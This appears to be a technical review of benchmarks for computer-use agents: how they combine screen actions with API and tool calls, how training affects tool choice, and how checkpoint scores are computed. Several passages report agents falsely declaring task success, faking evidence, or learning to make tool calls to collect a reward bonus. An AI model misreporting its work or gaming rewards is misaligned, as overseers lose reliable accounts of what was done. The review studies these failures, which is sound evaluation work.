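In one published run, Claude Opus 4.7 combined screen actions with a shell command to fill in an insurance form that required a Chinese name. The screen tool's typing action dropped the Chinese characters, and pasting them failed too, so the agent typed them through the shell. It then went back to the screen to drag a puzzle piece into place, which the form required before submission. A screen tool that could enter Chinese characters would have made the shell command unnecessary.

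Running in OpenClaw with both the screen and the command line, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 40 of WeaveBench's 114 tasks (35.1%). It passed two tasks (1.8%) with only the screen and four (3.5%) with only the command line. GPT-5.5 had similar results, passing 33.3% with both, 0.8% with only the screen and 2.6% with only the command line.

Much of this gap comes from how the tasks were selected. If designers admit only tasks that need both routes, an agent with one route should fail nearly all of them. The result is a useful check on the selection, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary work needs both. Of the 114 tasks, 91 start from a real problem and link to a public post by a user who had it. But Li and colleagues first had experts define ways to use the screen and command line together, then looked for tasks that fitted.

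The single-route scores may also be lower than they need to be. The screen-only runs filled the model's input with screenshots. The command-line result is a little puzzling, because GPT-5.5 did much of its screen work through shell commands even when it had dedicated screen tools. One possible explanation is that a shell command can save a screenshot to a file without showing it to the model.

It is also unclear whether screen-heavy work is what limits agents. Li and colleagues write that 3D work and design, the two most screen-heavy areas, had the lowest pass rates for every model that passed more than a few tasks, but their table shows that GPT-5.5 did best on design, at 40%, and worst on web development, at 21.4%. Each area has only 10 to 18 tasks, so one task can change its score by up to ten percentage points.

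### The program around the model can matter more than the tools

The comparison of four agent programs by Li and colleagues, mentioned earlier, covered GPT-5.5 as well as Claude Opus 4.7. The pass rates were:

| Agent program | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| Codex CLI | 35.1% | 13.2% |
| OpenClaw | 33.3% | 35.1% |
| Hermes Agent | 31.6% | 28.1% |

Each model scored highest in its own developer's program and lowest in the program from the other model's developer. The gap was 20 points for GPT-5.5 and 28 for Claude Opus 4.7. Li and colleagues think that tool format, prompt style and agent loop design interact with how each model learned to use tools.

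These differences are much larger than the gain from adding MCP tools in MCPWorld, which used one agent program. A different program might have produced a larger gain, or none. The amount of reasoning also matters. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 passed 10.5% of WeaveBench's tasks at its low reasoning setting and 33.3% at its high one.

On the benchmark's project page, Li and colleagues contrast the best WeaveBench result, 41.2%, with scores above 78% for the same generation of models on OSWorld. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of coordinating two interfaces over a long task. That probably explains part of it, but WeaveBench's tasks also differ from OSWorld's in length, subject and grading, and a run scores zero if the judge model finds faked evidence. The comparison therefore can't isolate how much switching between interfaces lowers scores.

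### One route may be enough for a strong model

Li and colleagues made a more direct comparison on OSWorld by running GPT-5.5 on the same tasks in two ways. It passed 77.3% of the tasks as a screen agent using screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and 79.1% as a command-line agent that never saw the screen and controlled the web browser through code.

The command-line agent averaged 14.3 steps per task, and the screen agent averaged 29.0. The difference was largest in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc, where the command-line agent took 9.8 steps and the screen agent took 30.3, though their pass rates were nearly the same. A single command can change a whole file, while the screen agent has to work through the menus and cells.

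Accuracy varied by app, and not always as expected. The command-line agent did better in the image editor GIMP (57.7% vs. 42.3%), while the screen agent did better in the word processor LibreOffice Writer (87.0% vs. 78.3%). The screen agent also did slightly better on the multi-app tasks (83.7% vs. 79.2%), but it took an average of 42.3 steps, compared with 16.4 for the command-line agent.

These scores come from a judge model rather than OSWorld's own checks, so they are not directly comparable with official results. Li and colleagues used the judge for both agents and reviewed its decisions by hand. They acknowledge that the judge may be biased against the screen agent on impossible tasks, because it could miss a refusal that appears only on the screen.

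In the earlier comparisons, from 2025, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 40.1% of OSWorld's tasks using only the screen, so there were many failures for API calls to prevent. An agent that already completes more than three quarters of the tasks has less room to improve, and calls may mainly save it steps.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, offer more evidence that the gap in accuracy is closing. They tested recent versions of Google's Gemini Flash on four kinds of task: finding a destination in a 3D scene, finding one with the help of a guide, marking parts of objects in a 3D scan, and tracking objects in video. They tested each kind with both a graphical interface and an API that offered the same operations. The models scored higher with the graphical interface on two kinds and with the API on the other two, and the difference was never more than four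 points.

This comparison suggests that pointing and clicking is no longer much of a handicap in itself. It doesn't test whether API calls help by replacing many screen steps, because both interfaces offered the same operations. Aggarwal and Welleck also cite their earlier work, which found that the gap between screen-only and API-assisted agents narrowed across generations of Claude, and a 2026 evaluation by NeoCognition, in which the strongest agents did at least as well through the screen as through APIs. They expect capable agents to succeed equally often with either interface, though perhaps not with equal efficiency.

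The newest hybrid results still show some improvement in accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested their interface, which combines code, the accessibility tree and the screen, on OSWorld 2.0, a successor to OSWorld with longer workflows. With the interface, Claude Opus 5 fully completed 35.19% of the tasks, 3.76 points more than its official result, at 20% lower cost. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72.37% with partial credit.

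Some of the improvement comes from how well the routes work together, not just from having more of them. Wang and colleagues also compared their interface with CUA Driver, an open-source interface that offers the same three routes. With GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, theirs scored 3.55 points higher. Across four other models on the original OSWorld, it scored 6.48 points higher on average, with 17% fewer steps and 30% lower cost. One likely reason is that their interface lets the model send several actions in one call and returns a short list of what changed, so the model doesn't need a new view of the screen after each action.

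## Do agents choose well between the screen and an API call?

At each step, an agent that can use both the screen and API calls has to judge whether any available tool fits and, if one does, pick it and fill in its parameters. After the call, it has to decide whether the tool's reply is enough or whether to check the screen.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolCUA*, describe a run in which the agent gets all of this right. The agent has to add two folders to a VS Code workspace. It calls the `add_folder` tool once for each folder, and both calls return a success message. VS Code then opens a dialog asking whether the user trusts the files' authors, and the agent clicks "Yes". If it had stopped after the second success message, the dialog would still have been open.

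The agent often has to look up the values for a tool's parameters. In another example, it has to build two pivot tables, which summarise a spreadsheet by category. It first calls a tool that returns the contents of the sheet, because it must specify which columns to use when it calls the tool that creates a pivot table.

An agent can make a reasonable choice and still fail because of a small mistake. In *EE-MCP*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that had to open Chrome's print dialog. It tried to call a tool but wrote the name with a dot where the system expected underscores, then spent 17 steps clicking around before it failed. Pressing Ctrl+P would have opened the dialog in one step.

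### What the Tool Invocation Rate measures

OSWorld-MCP includes a score for these decisions, the Tool Invocation Rate (TIR), which Jia and colleagues define as:

TIR = (n_t + n_g) / (N_t + N_g)

- N_t is the number of tasks where reviewers judged that a tool would make the work substantially more efficient (250).
- N_g is the number of tasks where they judged that no tool would (111).
- n_t is the number of N_t tasks that the agent completed with at least one tool call.
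- n_g is the number of N_g tasks that the agent completed without calling a tool.

Both n_t and n_g count only completed tasks, so TIR can't be higher than accuracy. Accuracy minus TIR is the share of tasks that the agent completed by the route the reviewers didn't favour in their labels.

With a limit of 50 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet had an accuracy of 43.3% and a TIR of 36.3%. Judging from its rates for the two groups of tasks, it completed about 88 of the 361 tasks with a tool and about 43 without one.

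The 36.3% includes 43 tasks on which Claude called no tool and excludes every task on which it called a tool and failed. Fan and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they cite it as the share of tasks on which Claude called a tool. The original paper makes this mistake easy, because in one place it describes TIR as the proportion of tasks completed using MCP tools.

Hu and colleagues counted tool calls on the 333 OSWorld-MCP tasks that can be completed. The table gives the average number per run.

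| Model | Tool useful, task passed | Tool useful, task failed | No useful tool, task passed | No useful tool, task failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.30 | 5.40 | 2.90 | 3.80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.90 | 1.33 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| ToolCUA-8B | 2.11 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Claude made many tool calls, including on tasks labeled as having no useful tool. These counts suggest that its calls did not always help, and that its TIR of 36.3% does not come from reluctance to use tools.

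Jia and colleagues report as one of their main findings that TIR rises with accuracy. Some of this relationship follows from the formula, because a model that completes more tasks has more that can count towards TIR. TIR ranges from 10.9% to 36.3% across their six models, but the share of each model's completed tasks that count towards it ranges only from 74% to 84%. Most of the variation in TIR therefore comes from how many tasks the models completed.

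A model can also get a TIR above zero without using tools. In Hu and colleagues' test, Qwen3-VL-8B made almost no calls but had a TIR of 8.41%, all from tasks that were labeled as screen tasks and that it completed on the screen.

The labels are debatable too. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that tools may still help with some of the tasks labeled for the screen. An agent that makes a helpful call on one of those tasks loses credit.

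### Filtering and reordering the tools

Removing the tool filter lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on OSWorld-MCP from 20.5% to 15.5%, and shuffling the filtered list raised it to 22.7%. Jia and colleagues' results for the two groups of tasks help explain why.

Without the filter, accuracy on the tasks suited to tools fell from 24.9% to 18.0%, and TIR on those tasks fell from 20.4% to 12.4%. The model completed fewer tasks with tools and only slightly more without them. Its average run also shortened from 11.4 steps to 8.8, so it didn't make up for the missing calls by working longer on the screen.

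Shuffling barely changed accuracy on the tasks suited to tools (24.9% before, 24.7% after). The whole gain came from the other tasks, where accuracy rose from 9.9% to 18.0%, or about nine more tasks. Jia and colleagues suggest that the order of the tools may hint at different ways of doing a task, but the gain could also be chance. In either case, the gain isn't evidence that the model chose tools better, even though its TIR rose from 16.8% to 18.6%.

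### The same tools helped one model and hurt another

Hu and colleagues report that adding tools lowered the accuracy of five existing models by 0.8 to 13.5 points. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 47.7% to 43.5%, whereas Jia and colleagues had found that tools helped it. The findings probably differ because Hu and colleagues compared scores from different setups. For the Claude models and EvoCUA-32B, they took the screen-only results from runs that OSWorld had published, but ran the tests with tools in OSWorld-MCP's own setup. The program around a model can change its score by more than these drops. The team produced the two Qwen results itself, so only those drops, of 0.8 and 3.0 points, are reasonable evidence that tools did harm.

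*Screenshots or Tools?* is better controlled. Fan and colleagues ran two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, Thinking and Instruct, on 309 OSWorld-MCP tasks, five times each, with the same program and tools. Only the Thinking version writes out its reasoning before it acts. Tools raised the Thinking version's accuracy from 30.5% to 34.5% and lowered the Instruct version's from 25.4% to 19.5%.

The non-reasoning model handled tools worse than the reasoning model. It never used the spreadsheet tools, and it made 97 calls to tools that don't exist, though all in two tasks. It also falsely declared success on 33.0% of the 309 tasks, compared with 21.7% for the reasoning model. Fan and colleagues suggest that without written reasoning, the model never checks whether it should use a tool. They call this an association because the two versions also differ in other ways.

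The reasoning model's gain and the other model's loss both came partly from Chrome, GIMP, Thunderbird and VLC, where neither model called any tools. Judging by the per-app results, these four apps account for about 1.8 points of the gain and 3.0 points of the loss. Fan and colleagues attribute such changes to the altered prompt and to chance. Without the four apps, the reasoning model still gains about 2.9 points and the other model still loses about 3.8.

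At least one applicable tool was available in 230 of the 309 tasks, but even the reasoning model called a tool in only 55 of those 230 (23.9%). Fan and colleagues call this shortfall the "adoption gap". In the media player VLC, 16 of the 17 tasks had an applicable tool, but neither model called one.

An applicable tool isn't always the better route, so 100% isn't the right target. The reasoning model's accuracy fell in the two apps where it used tools most, the word processor and the presentation program. In the word processor, it succeeded on 42% of the tasks where it called a tool and 82% of those where it didn't. It may have used tools on the harder tasks, but Fan and colleagues also found that it often called them with the wrong parameters.

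### Why a successful call can do nothing

Fan and colleagues then tried to close the gap with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. They added a bonus for each tool call that ran without an error, whether or not the agent completed the task. To keep the model from collecting easy bonuses, they gave none for repeated calls or calls that only read information.

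After 23 rounds of training on 24 tasks, the model's rate of tool use on spreadsheet tasks had risen from 0.03 to 0.33. But its accuracy stayed the same on the 48 held-out tasks, which it hadn't trained on. None of them went from fail to pass and stayed there, not even the seven spreadsheet tasks where a tool could have helped.

Between 98% and 100% of the calls returned no error, but calls to the more complicated tools didn't do what the task required. The model called a find-and-replace tool 23 times and a format-conversion tool 16 times, and none of those calls had the intended effect.

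This can happen because a success message usually confirms only that the command ran. Suppose the agent has to replace every date in a document and writes a search pattern that matches none of them. The tool changes nothing but still returns "success". Unless the agent looks at the document, it has no reason to try again, and it will probably report that the task is finished.

The tools are part of the problem. A reply that gave the number of replacements would reveal the mistake immediately. Before the final stage of training, Hu and colleagues rewrote their tools' replies to be shorter and more informative, which may have contributed to their results.

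On the steps where it applied, the bonus was also larger than the typical training signal from completing the task (0.1 against about 0.07), so the model learned mainly that making API calls was rewarded. The experiment shows that rewarding calls isn't enough, but it leaves open whether better calls would help.

Uninformative success messages also make it risky to skip checking the screen. Fan and colleagues tested a rule that omits the next screenshot after a successful call, reasoning that the reply already contains the result. Accuracy fell from 34.5% to 32.3%, which is within the range they attribute to chance. When they also cut past screenshots from four to two, the model's input shrank by about a third and accuracy fell to 30.6%.

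Training the model under the same rule removed that loss. The trained model scored 37.8%, compared with 33.0% for the untrained model with all its screenshots, at 53% of the input cost. Most of the improvement came from the 74 tasks it had trained on. On the other 235, it did about as well as before, so the benefit there was the lower cost.

### Training models to choose

Several teams have trained models specifically to combine screen actions with API calls. They all report higher scores, but these can come from better clicking as well as from better choices between the two.

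ToolCUA is the most direct attempt to teach an agent this choice. Hu and colleagues, mostly at Alibaba, started with the non-reasoning Qwen3-VL-8B. Recordings of agents that mix screen actions with tool calls are scarce, so they made their own from 10,000 recordings of successful screen-only runs. They used a language model to invent tools that could replace stretches of clicking, such as one that opens Chrome's language settings, and to write the calls an agent might have made. None of the 4,350 tools exists as working code. The team paired each call with the real screenshot taken after the clicks it replaced.

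They then turned some of the calls back into clicks and removed those tools from the list, so that the model would also learn to manage when a tool is missing. After imitating these recordings, the model practised on 5,000 steps where a recording switches between the screen and a tool. Finally, it worked on a live desktop with the following reward:

R = R_fmt + R_acc + 0.4 R_tool + 0.2 R_length

R_fmt rewards correctly formatted output, and R_acc rewards completing the task. R_tool rewards the agent for calling a tool on tasks where tools are labelled as helpful, and for calling none where they are labelled as unhelpful. R_length gives more reward to runs that are shorter than the model's other attempts at the same task. Failed runs receive neither of the last two rewards, so the agent can't get them by calling tools pointlessly or giving up early.

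Accuracy on OSWorld-MCP rose from 28.2% to 46.9%, and the average number of steps fell from 19.3 to 14.9. Most of the accuracy gain doesn't depend on tools, since the trained model still scored 42.9% with only the screen and tools added 3.9 points.

The test also overlaps with the training. Of the 339 tasks in the final training stage, 141 came directly from OSWorld, whose tasks OSWorld-MCP reuses, and another 124 were rewritten or expanded versions of existing tasks. A cleaner test used 107 tasks on Windows, which the model hadn't trained on. Tools raised the trained model's accuracy from 37.7% to 40.5%, while they lowered the untrained model's from 28.0% to 26.8%. The trained model's gain is encouraging, but it amounts to only three tasks.

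ToolCUA also uses tools less than its average of 2.11 calls suggests. It passed 45.8% of the tasks labeled as suited to tools, but only 15.1% with a tool call, so about two thirds of its successes used the screen alone. Its overall TIR of 24.3% is well below Claude 4 Sonnet's 35.7% in the same comparison, yet it completed more tasks than Claude 4 Sonnet and took fewer steps on average than any other model tested. Either too many tasks are labeled as suited to tools, or an agent can do well while skipping many useful calls.

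In *UltraCUA*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on working tools instead of imagined ones. The team, from Apple and the University of Hong Kong, collected hundreds of tools from software manuals, open-source projects and code written by other agents. Some of these tools only press a key combination. An agent built around OpenAI's o3 attempted more than 17,000 generated tasks, and two existing screen agents then learned from 26,800 of its successful runs. The team then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success, −1 for failure and an extra 0.3 for a success that included a tool call.

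On OSWorld, with a limit of 15 steps, the smaller agent's score rose from 23.4% to 27.0% after imitation and to 28.9% after reinforcement learning. The larger agent's score rose from 33.3% to 39.0% and then to 41.0%. When Yang and colleagues took the tools away from the smaller agent after imitation, it scored 25.1%, so tools account for about half of its gain at that stage.

Reinforcement learning made the agent use tools less overall, despite the bonus for using them. Failed runs with tool calls fell from 122 to 66, while successful runs with tool calls rose by 5%. Yang and colleagues conclude that many of the earlier calls were harmful. But accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, so many of the runs that no longer used tools probably still failed.

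Yang and colleagues rewarded the agent only when the whole task succeeded, and it became more selective. Fan and colleagues' model, which got a bonus for any new call that ran, made more calls instead.

*ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to use both screen actions and API calls but didn't reward the choice between them. The agents first imitated more than 180,000 steps from successful runs. During reinforcement learning, every correctly formatted action in a successful run earned 1, and every other action earned 0. The best agent reached 48.9% on OSWorld. In a stage-by-stage test with another model, accuracy rose from 15.2% to 31.9% after imitation and to 45.8% after two rounds of reinforcement learning. Those figures combine improvements in clicking, planning and API use, so they don't show how much better the agents became at choosing between the screen and an API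 call.

EE-MCP used far less data, starting with 44 demonstrations by Claude Sonnet 4 and ending with 79 training examples. It compared imitation with an "experience bank", a set of short written rules that a language model derives by comparing successful and failed runs. The rules go into the prompt, so the model needs no further training. One rule is to press Ctrl+P to print, and with it the agent solved the earlier print task in one step.

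| App | Before | With written rules | With imitation and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (45 tasks) | 60.0% | 62.2% | 77.8% |
| VS Code (30 tasks) | 53.3% | 63.3% | 43.3% |
| LibreOffice Calc (45 tasks) | 44.4% | 46.7% | 42.2% |

He and colleagues take this to mean that imitation teaches the model how to call a tool, which helps in Chrome because many tasks there match a single tool. In their view, the rules teach it when to call a tool and when to use the screen, which matters more in VS Code.

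This explanation rests on little data. The gain from rules is three tasks in VS Code and one in each of the other two apps. The Chrome result is larger, at eight tasks, but the published procedure collects demonstrations on the same tasks it later uses for testing, so the model may partly have remembered them. Claude also served as both demonstrator and judge. In Chrome, tool calls fell from 43.7% to 36.3% of the model's actions as its pass rate peaked, which suggests that it was making better calls rather than more of them.

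### Separating routing from clicking on phones

An agent can fail because it chose the wrong route, or because it chose the right one and then missed a button. *PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) proposes categories that separate choosing the wrong route from other agent errors: not knowing about a tool, giving a tool the wrong parameters, failing to find something on the screen, stopping too early and claiming a result that doesn't exist. Failures caused by an unstable app or a faulty check are also classified separately. The paper doesn't give counts for the categories, so the best evidence comes from its pass rates.

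In their agent, built at Tencent, a controller model plans the task, runs commands and calls tools, and hands limited screen jobs to a second model. The controller has instructions to prefer a reliable command or tool and to use the screen when neither will work. The program gives the controller a short index of tool families rather than filtering the tools automatically, and the controller loads a family's full instructions when it needs them.

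This setup let the team change one model at a time. With DeepSeek V4 flash as the controller, replacing the weaker screen model with the stronger one raised the pass rate from 68.7% to 74.8%. With the stronger screen model in place, replacing the controller HY3-preview with DeepSeek raised the pass rate from 57.3% to 74.8%. Changing the controller therefore made a bigger difference than changing the screen model. But the controller handles both reasoning and routing, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

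Li and colleagues also tested ByteDance's Seed2.0-Pro on its own and inside their program, where it served as both the controller and the screen model. The program raised its pass rate from 28.6% to 74.3% on tasks that benefit from tools such as email, search or document creation. On single-app tasks that rely on the screen, the pass rate fell from 76.7% to 63.3%. The model could evidently operate those screens, so the drop probably comes from the program, either because the controller chose a poor route or gave the screen model unclear instructions. Better choices explain only part of the large gain, since the program also gave the model tools it didn't have before.

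### Is the obstacle willingness or skill?

Researchers disagree about why agents don't get more out of their tools. Jia and colleagues emphasise that models use tools too little. Hu and colleagues think that the main difficulty is knowing when to switch between the screen and tools, and that models can err in either direction. Yang and colleagues found an agent that improved by calling tools less. He and colleagues think the answer depends on the app. Fan and colleagues argue that models' willingness to use tools is easy to change, and that the real obstacle is their poor understanding of what a tool will do with the parameters they give it.

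Fan and colleagues have the most direct evidence, because they changed how often a model called tools and little else. Other results fit their view. When Hu and colleagues skipped the invented recordings and trained their model with rewards alone, it made almost no tool calls for most of its training. A reward can't reinforce a call that the model never tries, so the recordings had to teach it to use tools first. ToolCUA and UltraCUA both learned from examples of tool use before they were rewarded for it, and both did somewhat better with tools than without.

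The choice of route still matters, because a model that fills in a call's parameters well can waste calls on tasks that don't need them, as Claude 4 Sonnet seems to have done. The training studies also used fairly small models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and a stronger model may already have the skill the smaller ones lacked. The phone results suggest this, since Seed2.0-Pro did far better on tasks that benefit from tools once it had access to them and was told to prefer them.

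When Fan and colleagues added tool documentation to a small model's prompt, the model called those tools three times as often, but its accuracy didn't change.

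## How do checkpoints score a run?

A checkpoint score depends on what a benchmark's designers count as progress, what evidence they accept, when they check for it and how much each checkpoint is worth. These choices vary widely, so 50% on one benchmark can mean something quite different from 50% on another.

### From software tests to agents

Deng and colleagues borrowed checkpoints for Mobile-Bench from automated testing, where they show whether a program runs its parts in the expected order. They note that a program can do this and still produce the wrong result. They also had to adapt the method to language models, which may use different words for the same thing.

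Two other teams published similar scores in 2024. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, divide each goal into subgoals. Their tasks include games, websites and household chores in a text simulation. One chore is to clean an egg and put it in the microwave. Its four subgoals are to open the fridge, take out the egg, clean it in the sink and put it in the microwave. After each step, a program compares the current state with the subgoals and updates a progress rate:

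r_t = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) × Σ_k f(s_i, g_k)

- K is the number of subgoals.
- s_i is the state after step i.
- f(s_i, g_k) is 1 if that state matches subgoal g_k, and 0 if it doesn't.

When the agent opens the fridge, its progress rises from 0 to 0.25. Because the formula takes the maximum so far, the agent keeps its best score even if it later undoes some of its work.

This method needs one correct sequence of subgoals for each task, and Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of their problems to meet that requirement. An agent can take detours between subgoals, but it gets no credit for a route that bypasses the subgoals.

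Nobody can edit the live web in this way, so *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) uses "key nodes", steps that every successful path has to include. One task is to find top-rated upcoming adventure movies on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. An agent may start from the site's home page or from a search engine, and may filter by genre before or after sorting by popularity. Whichever path it takes, it has to reach the page of upcoming movies, apply the genre filter and sort the list, so these are the three key nodes.

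A program recognises a key node by the page's address, the element the agent used or the value in that element. Depending on the node, the address, element or value must match exactly, contain certain text or have the right meaning, as judged by a language model. Pan and colleagues prefer page addresses because a redesign is less likely to break them. Their completion rate is the share of key nodes the agent reaches, and a task counts as a success only if the agent reaches all of them.

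Some tasks don't have clear key nodes. Pan and colleagues considered 780 tasks. They dropped 96 because the websites had changed too much, and another 142 because the task was ambiguous or the key nodes were hard to define. Their benchmark therefore leans towards tasks with obvious milestones, and the same is probably true of most benchmarks that use checkpoints.

The Mobile-Bench paper cites neither AgentBoard nor WebCanvas, so the three teams may well have arrived at the idea separately.

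### What Mobile-Bench looks for

In Mobile-Bench, a checkpoint is a piece of text that a program looks for in the action history. There are three types:

- A package is the unique name of an Android app, such as `ctrip.android.view` for the travel app Ctrip. Finding it in the history shows that the agent used the right app.
- A key phrase is a short phrase from the user's request that the agent should press or type on the screen, such as "Shanghai".
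- An API checkpoint is an adb command that the agent should send.

Key phrases make up about 49% of the checkpoints, API commands 29% and packages 21%.

Deng and colleagues report the score at two levels. Level one counts only packages, so it measures whether the agent chose the right apps. Level two counts packages, key phrases and API commands, so it measures how closely the agent followed the expected path through those apps.

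GPT-4 wrote both the multi-app tasks and their checkpoints. Its instructions were to take key phrases from the request, use nouns and keep them as short as possible. Deng and colleagues compared the generated checkpoints for 100 of these tasks with human-written ones and report an overlap of 80%.

That figure is the share of GPT-4's checkpoints that people also chose. People wrote 623 checkpoints and GPT-4 wrote 513, with 412 in common. So about a third of the steps that people considered important have no generated checkpoint, and an agent gets no credit for completing them.

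### How Mobile-Bench combines its checkpoints

A request can have several acceptable solutions. For the request for flights next Friday, mentioned earlier, Mobile-Bench writes the expected apps as:

Amap & (Ctrip | Qunar)

The key phrases for the same task are a list in square brackets:

[flight, Beijing, Shanghai, next Friday]

Each symbol has its own scoring rule. In the formulas below, AH is the action history, and CC, DC and SC are the sets of items under each rule.

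| Rule | Symbol | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All of the items ("conjunctive") | & | 1 if every item in CC is in AH, otherwise 0 |
| Any of the items ("disjunctive") | \| | 1 if at least one item in DC is in AH, otherwise 0 |
| Listed items ("sequential") | [ ] | number of items in both SC and AH ÷ number of items in SC |

An agent that opens Amap but neither travel app scores 0 on the package checkpoint, because "&" gives no partial credit. If it matches three of the four key phrases, it scores 0.75 for the list.

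The printed formula only counts matches, although the name "sequential" suggests that the agent has to match the items in order. Deng and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4 describe the same rule, with the count going up by one for each item passed. An agent that types the cities before it presses "flight" therefore gets the same score as one that types them afterwards. An agent can even enter Shanghai as the departure city and Beijing as the destination and still match both names. To test order, the formula would have to compare the positions of the matches in the action history.

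Deng and colleagues write that the final score is a weighted sum, but they don't give the weights. In the main text, the sum combines the scores from the three rules, but in the appendix it combines the scores for the three types of checkpoint.

### A flight search with the wrong date

In one example, the user asks for air tickets from Beijing to Shanghai on December 12th, and the expected app is Ctrip. The task has one package, four key phrases and one API command, which makes six checkpoints.

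| Checkpoint | What the agent did | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Package: Ctrip | Worked in Ctrip | Yes |
| API command: open the flight-search page | Sent the command successfully | Yes |
| Key phrase: "air ticket" | Pressed it | Yes |
| Key phrase: "Beijing" | Typed it in place of Chengdu | Yes |
| Key phrase: "Shanghai" | Typed it in place of Chongqing | Yes |
| Key phrase: "December 12th" | Tried to type it in place of January 25th, but the action failed | No |

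The agent scores 1/1 at level one and 5/6, or about 83%, at level two.

The text "December 12th" appears in the action history, but in an entry marked as a failure, and only successful actions count. Without that rule, the agent would have scored 6/6 even though it never entered the date. It pressed the search button after the failure anyway, so it presumably got flights for January 25th.

The weights are missing, but the example's score of 5/6 matches equal weights for all six checkpoints. If the three types each carried a third of the weight, the score would be (1 + 3/4 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 92%. Equal weight for each checkpoint is therefore more likely, though this inference rests on a single example.

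Suppose another agent opens Ctrip by tapping its icon, finds the flight search on the screen and enters everything correctly, including the date. It misses only the API command, so it also scores 5/6. The level-two score doesn't distinguish this successful search from the one with the wrong date because it measures how closely an agent followed the expected path. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that checkpoints make it hard to judge the quality of the final outcome, and they also report a pass rate.

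### Points for progress and a bonus for finishing

A designer can give checkpoints explicit weights so that more important steps earn more points. *The Agent Company* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company where agents browse internal websites, write code and message simulated colleagues. Each of its 175 tasks has several checkpoints, with points assigned by importance. A checkpoint may require the agent to complete an action, produce accurate data or contact the right person.

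The benchmark, TheAgentCompany, reports two scores. The full completion score, S_full, is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. The partial completion score is:

S_partial = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × S_full

An agent that earns three of four points scores 0.5 × 3/4, or 37.5%. If it earns the fourth point, its score rises to 100%. An unfinished run always scores below 50%. Xu and colleagues chose this formula to reward progress while giving agents a strong incentive to finish.

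The bonus makes the average partial score easy to misread. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average partial score of 39.3%. Solving the formula for the average share of points shows that it earned about 48% of them (2 × 39.3 − 30.3). A benchmark that simply reports the share of points would have scored the same runs nine percentage points higher.

The number of checkpoints matters as well as their weight. Milsom (2025) extended TheAgentCompany with finance tasks in *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, and criticised the original for often having fewer than three checkpoints per task, each worth many points. With so few checkpoints, a grader can't tell whether an agent failed to find the data, miscalculated or saved the result in the wrong place.

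Milsom used three to five checkpoints per task. In one task, the agent has to summarise a client's net worth. It gets one point for reading the client's assets and liabilities, one for the correct totals, and two for saving a one-line file in the right folder and format.

He also added a rule he calls "make-good" credit. On some tasks that depend on a final file, an agent that produces the file correctly also gets the points for the earlier checkpoints, even if the action history lacks the expected evidence for them. This is useful when agents can choose between the screen and API calls, since an agent may read the right file in a way the grader doesn't recognise.

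### Checking during the run or at the end

Milsom's graders run only after the agent has finished, whereas *CRAB* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) checks after every action. CRAB has 120 tasks, which take place on an Android phone, a desktop computer or, in 18 cases, both. Its checkpoints form a graph, where an arrow from one checkpoint to another means the agent must satisfy the first before the grader tests the second.

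For example, one task is to open a shopping website, search for T-shirts, download the pages for the top ten items, and write a script that puts the relevant information into a spreadsheet. The script depends on the downloaded pages, so an arrow would run from the download to the spreadsheet. If two parts of a task don't depend on each other, no arrow connects them and the agent can do them in either order.

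A checkpoint is active if it has no arrows leading to it, or if the agent has satisfied every checkpoint that leads to it. After each action, a program tests all the active checkpoints against the current state of the devices. The completion ratio is then:

CR = C ÷ N

where C is the number of checkpoints that the agent has satisfied and N is the total number in the graph. The agent succeeds only if it satisfies all of them.

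A checkpoint in CRAB describes a state rather than an action. If an agent has to edit a file, the program checks that the file contains the edit, regardless of whether the agent used a graphical editor or the command line. That makes CRAB fairer than Mobile-Bench to agents that take an unexpected route. However, some checkpoints depend on earlier ones, so if the grader fails to recognise an early step, the agent gets no credit for correct work at any checkpoint that depends on that step.

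CRAB also measures progress per action by dividing the completion ratio by the number of actions. An agent that stops early can therefore score higher than one that finishes the task. For example, if a task has four checkpoints and the first takes one action, an agent that stops there scores 25% per action, while one that completes the task in ten actions scores 10%. WebCanvas has a similar measure, actions per key node, with the same problem. Both measures are meaningful only alongside the completion figures.

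MCPWorld's graders respond to events inside an app, so they can record a key step as it happens. In one example from Yan and colleagues, adding an item to a shopping cart is a key step and confirming the order is the final result. Shops usually empty the cart after an order, so a grader that checked only the end state would probably need other evidence that the item had been added.

In WebCanvas, CRAB and TheAgentCompany, a run succeeds only if it satisfies every checkpoint. MCPWorld tests the final goal separately, so an agent can succeed and still miss key steps. That is how Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with both the screen and MCP tools, got a key-step score more than five points below its pass rate. The gap means that some of the "key" steps weren't necessary.

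*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by the XLANG Lab and collaborators, instead describes a grader that checks only the final state and accepts the checkpoints in any order. The 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and have an average of 27.25 checkpoints each. If those checkpoints counted equally, missing one would lower an agent's score by less than four percentage points, compared with the 17 lost in the Mobile-Bench flight search.

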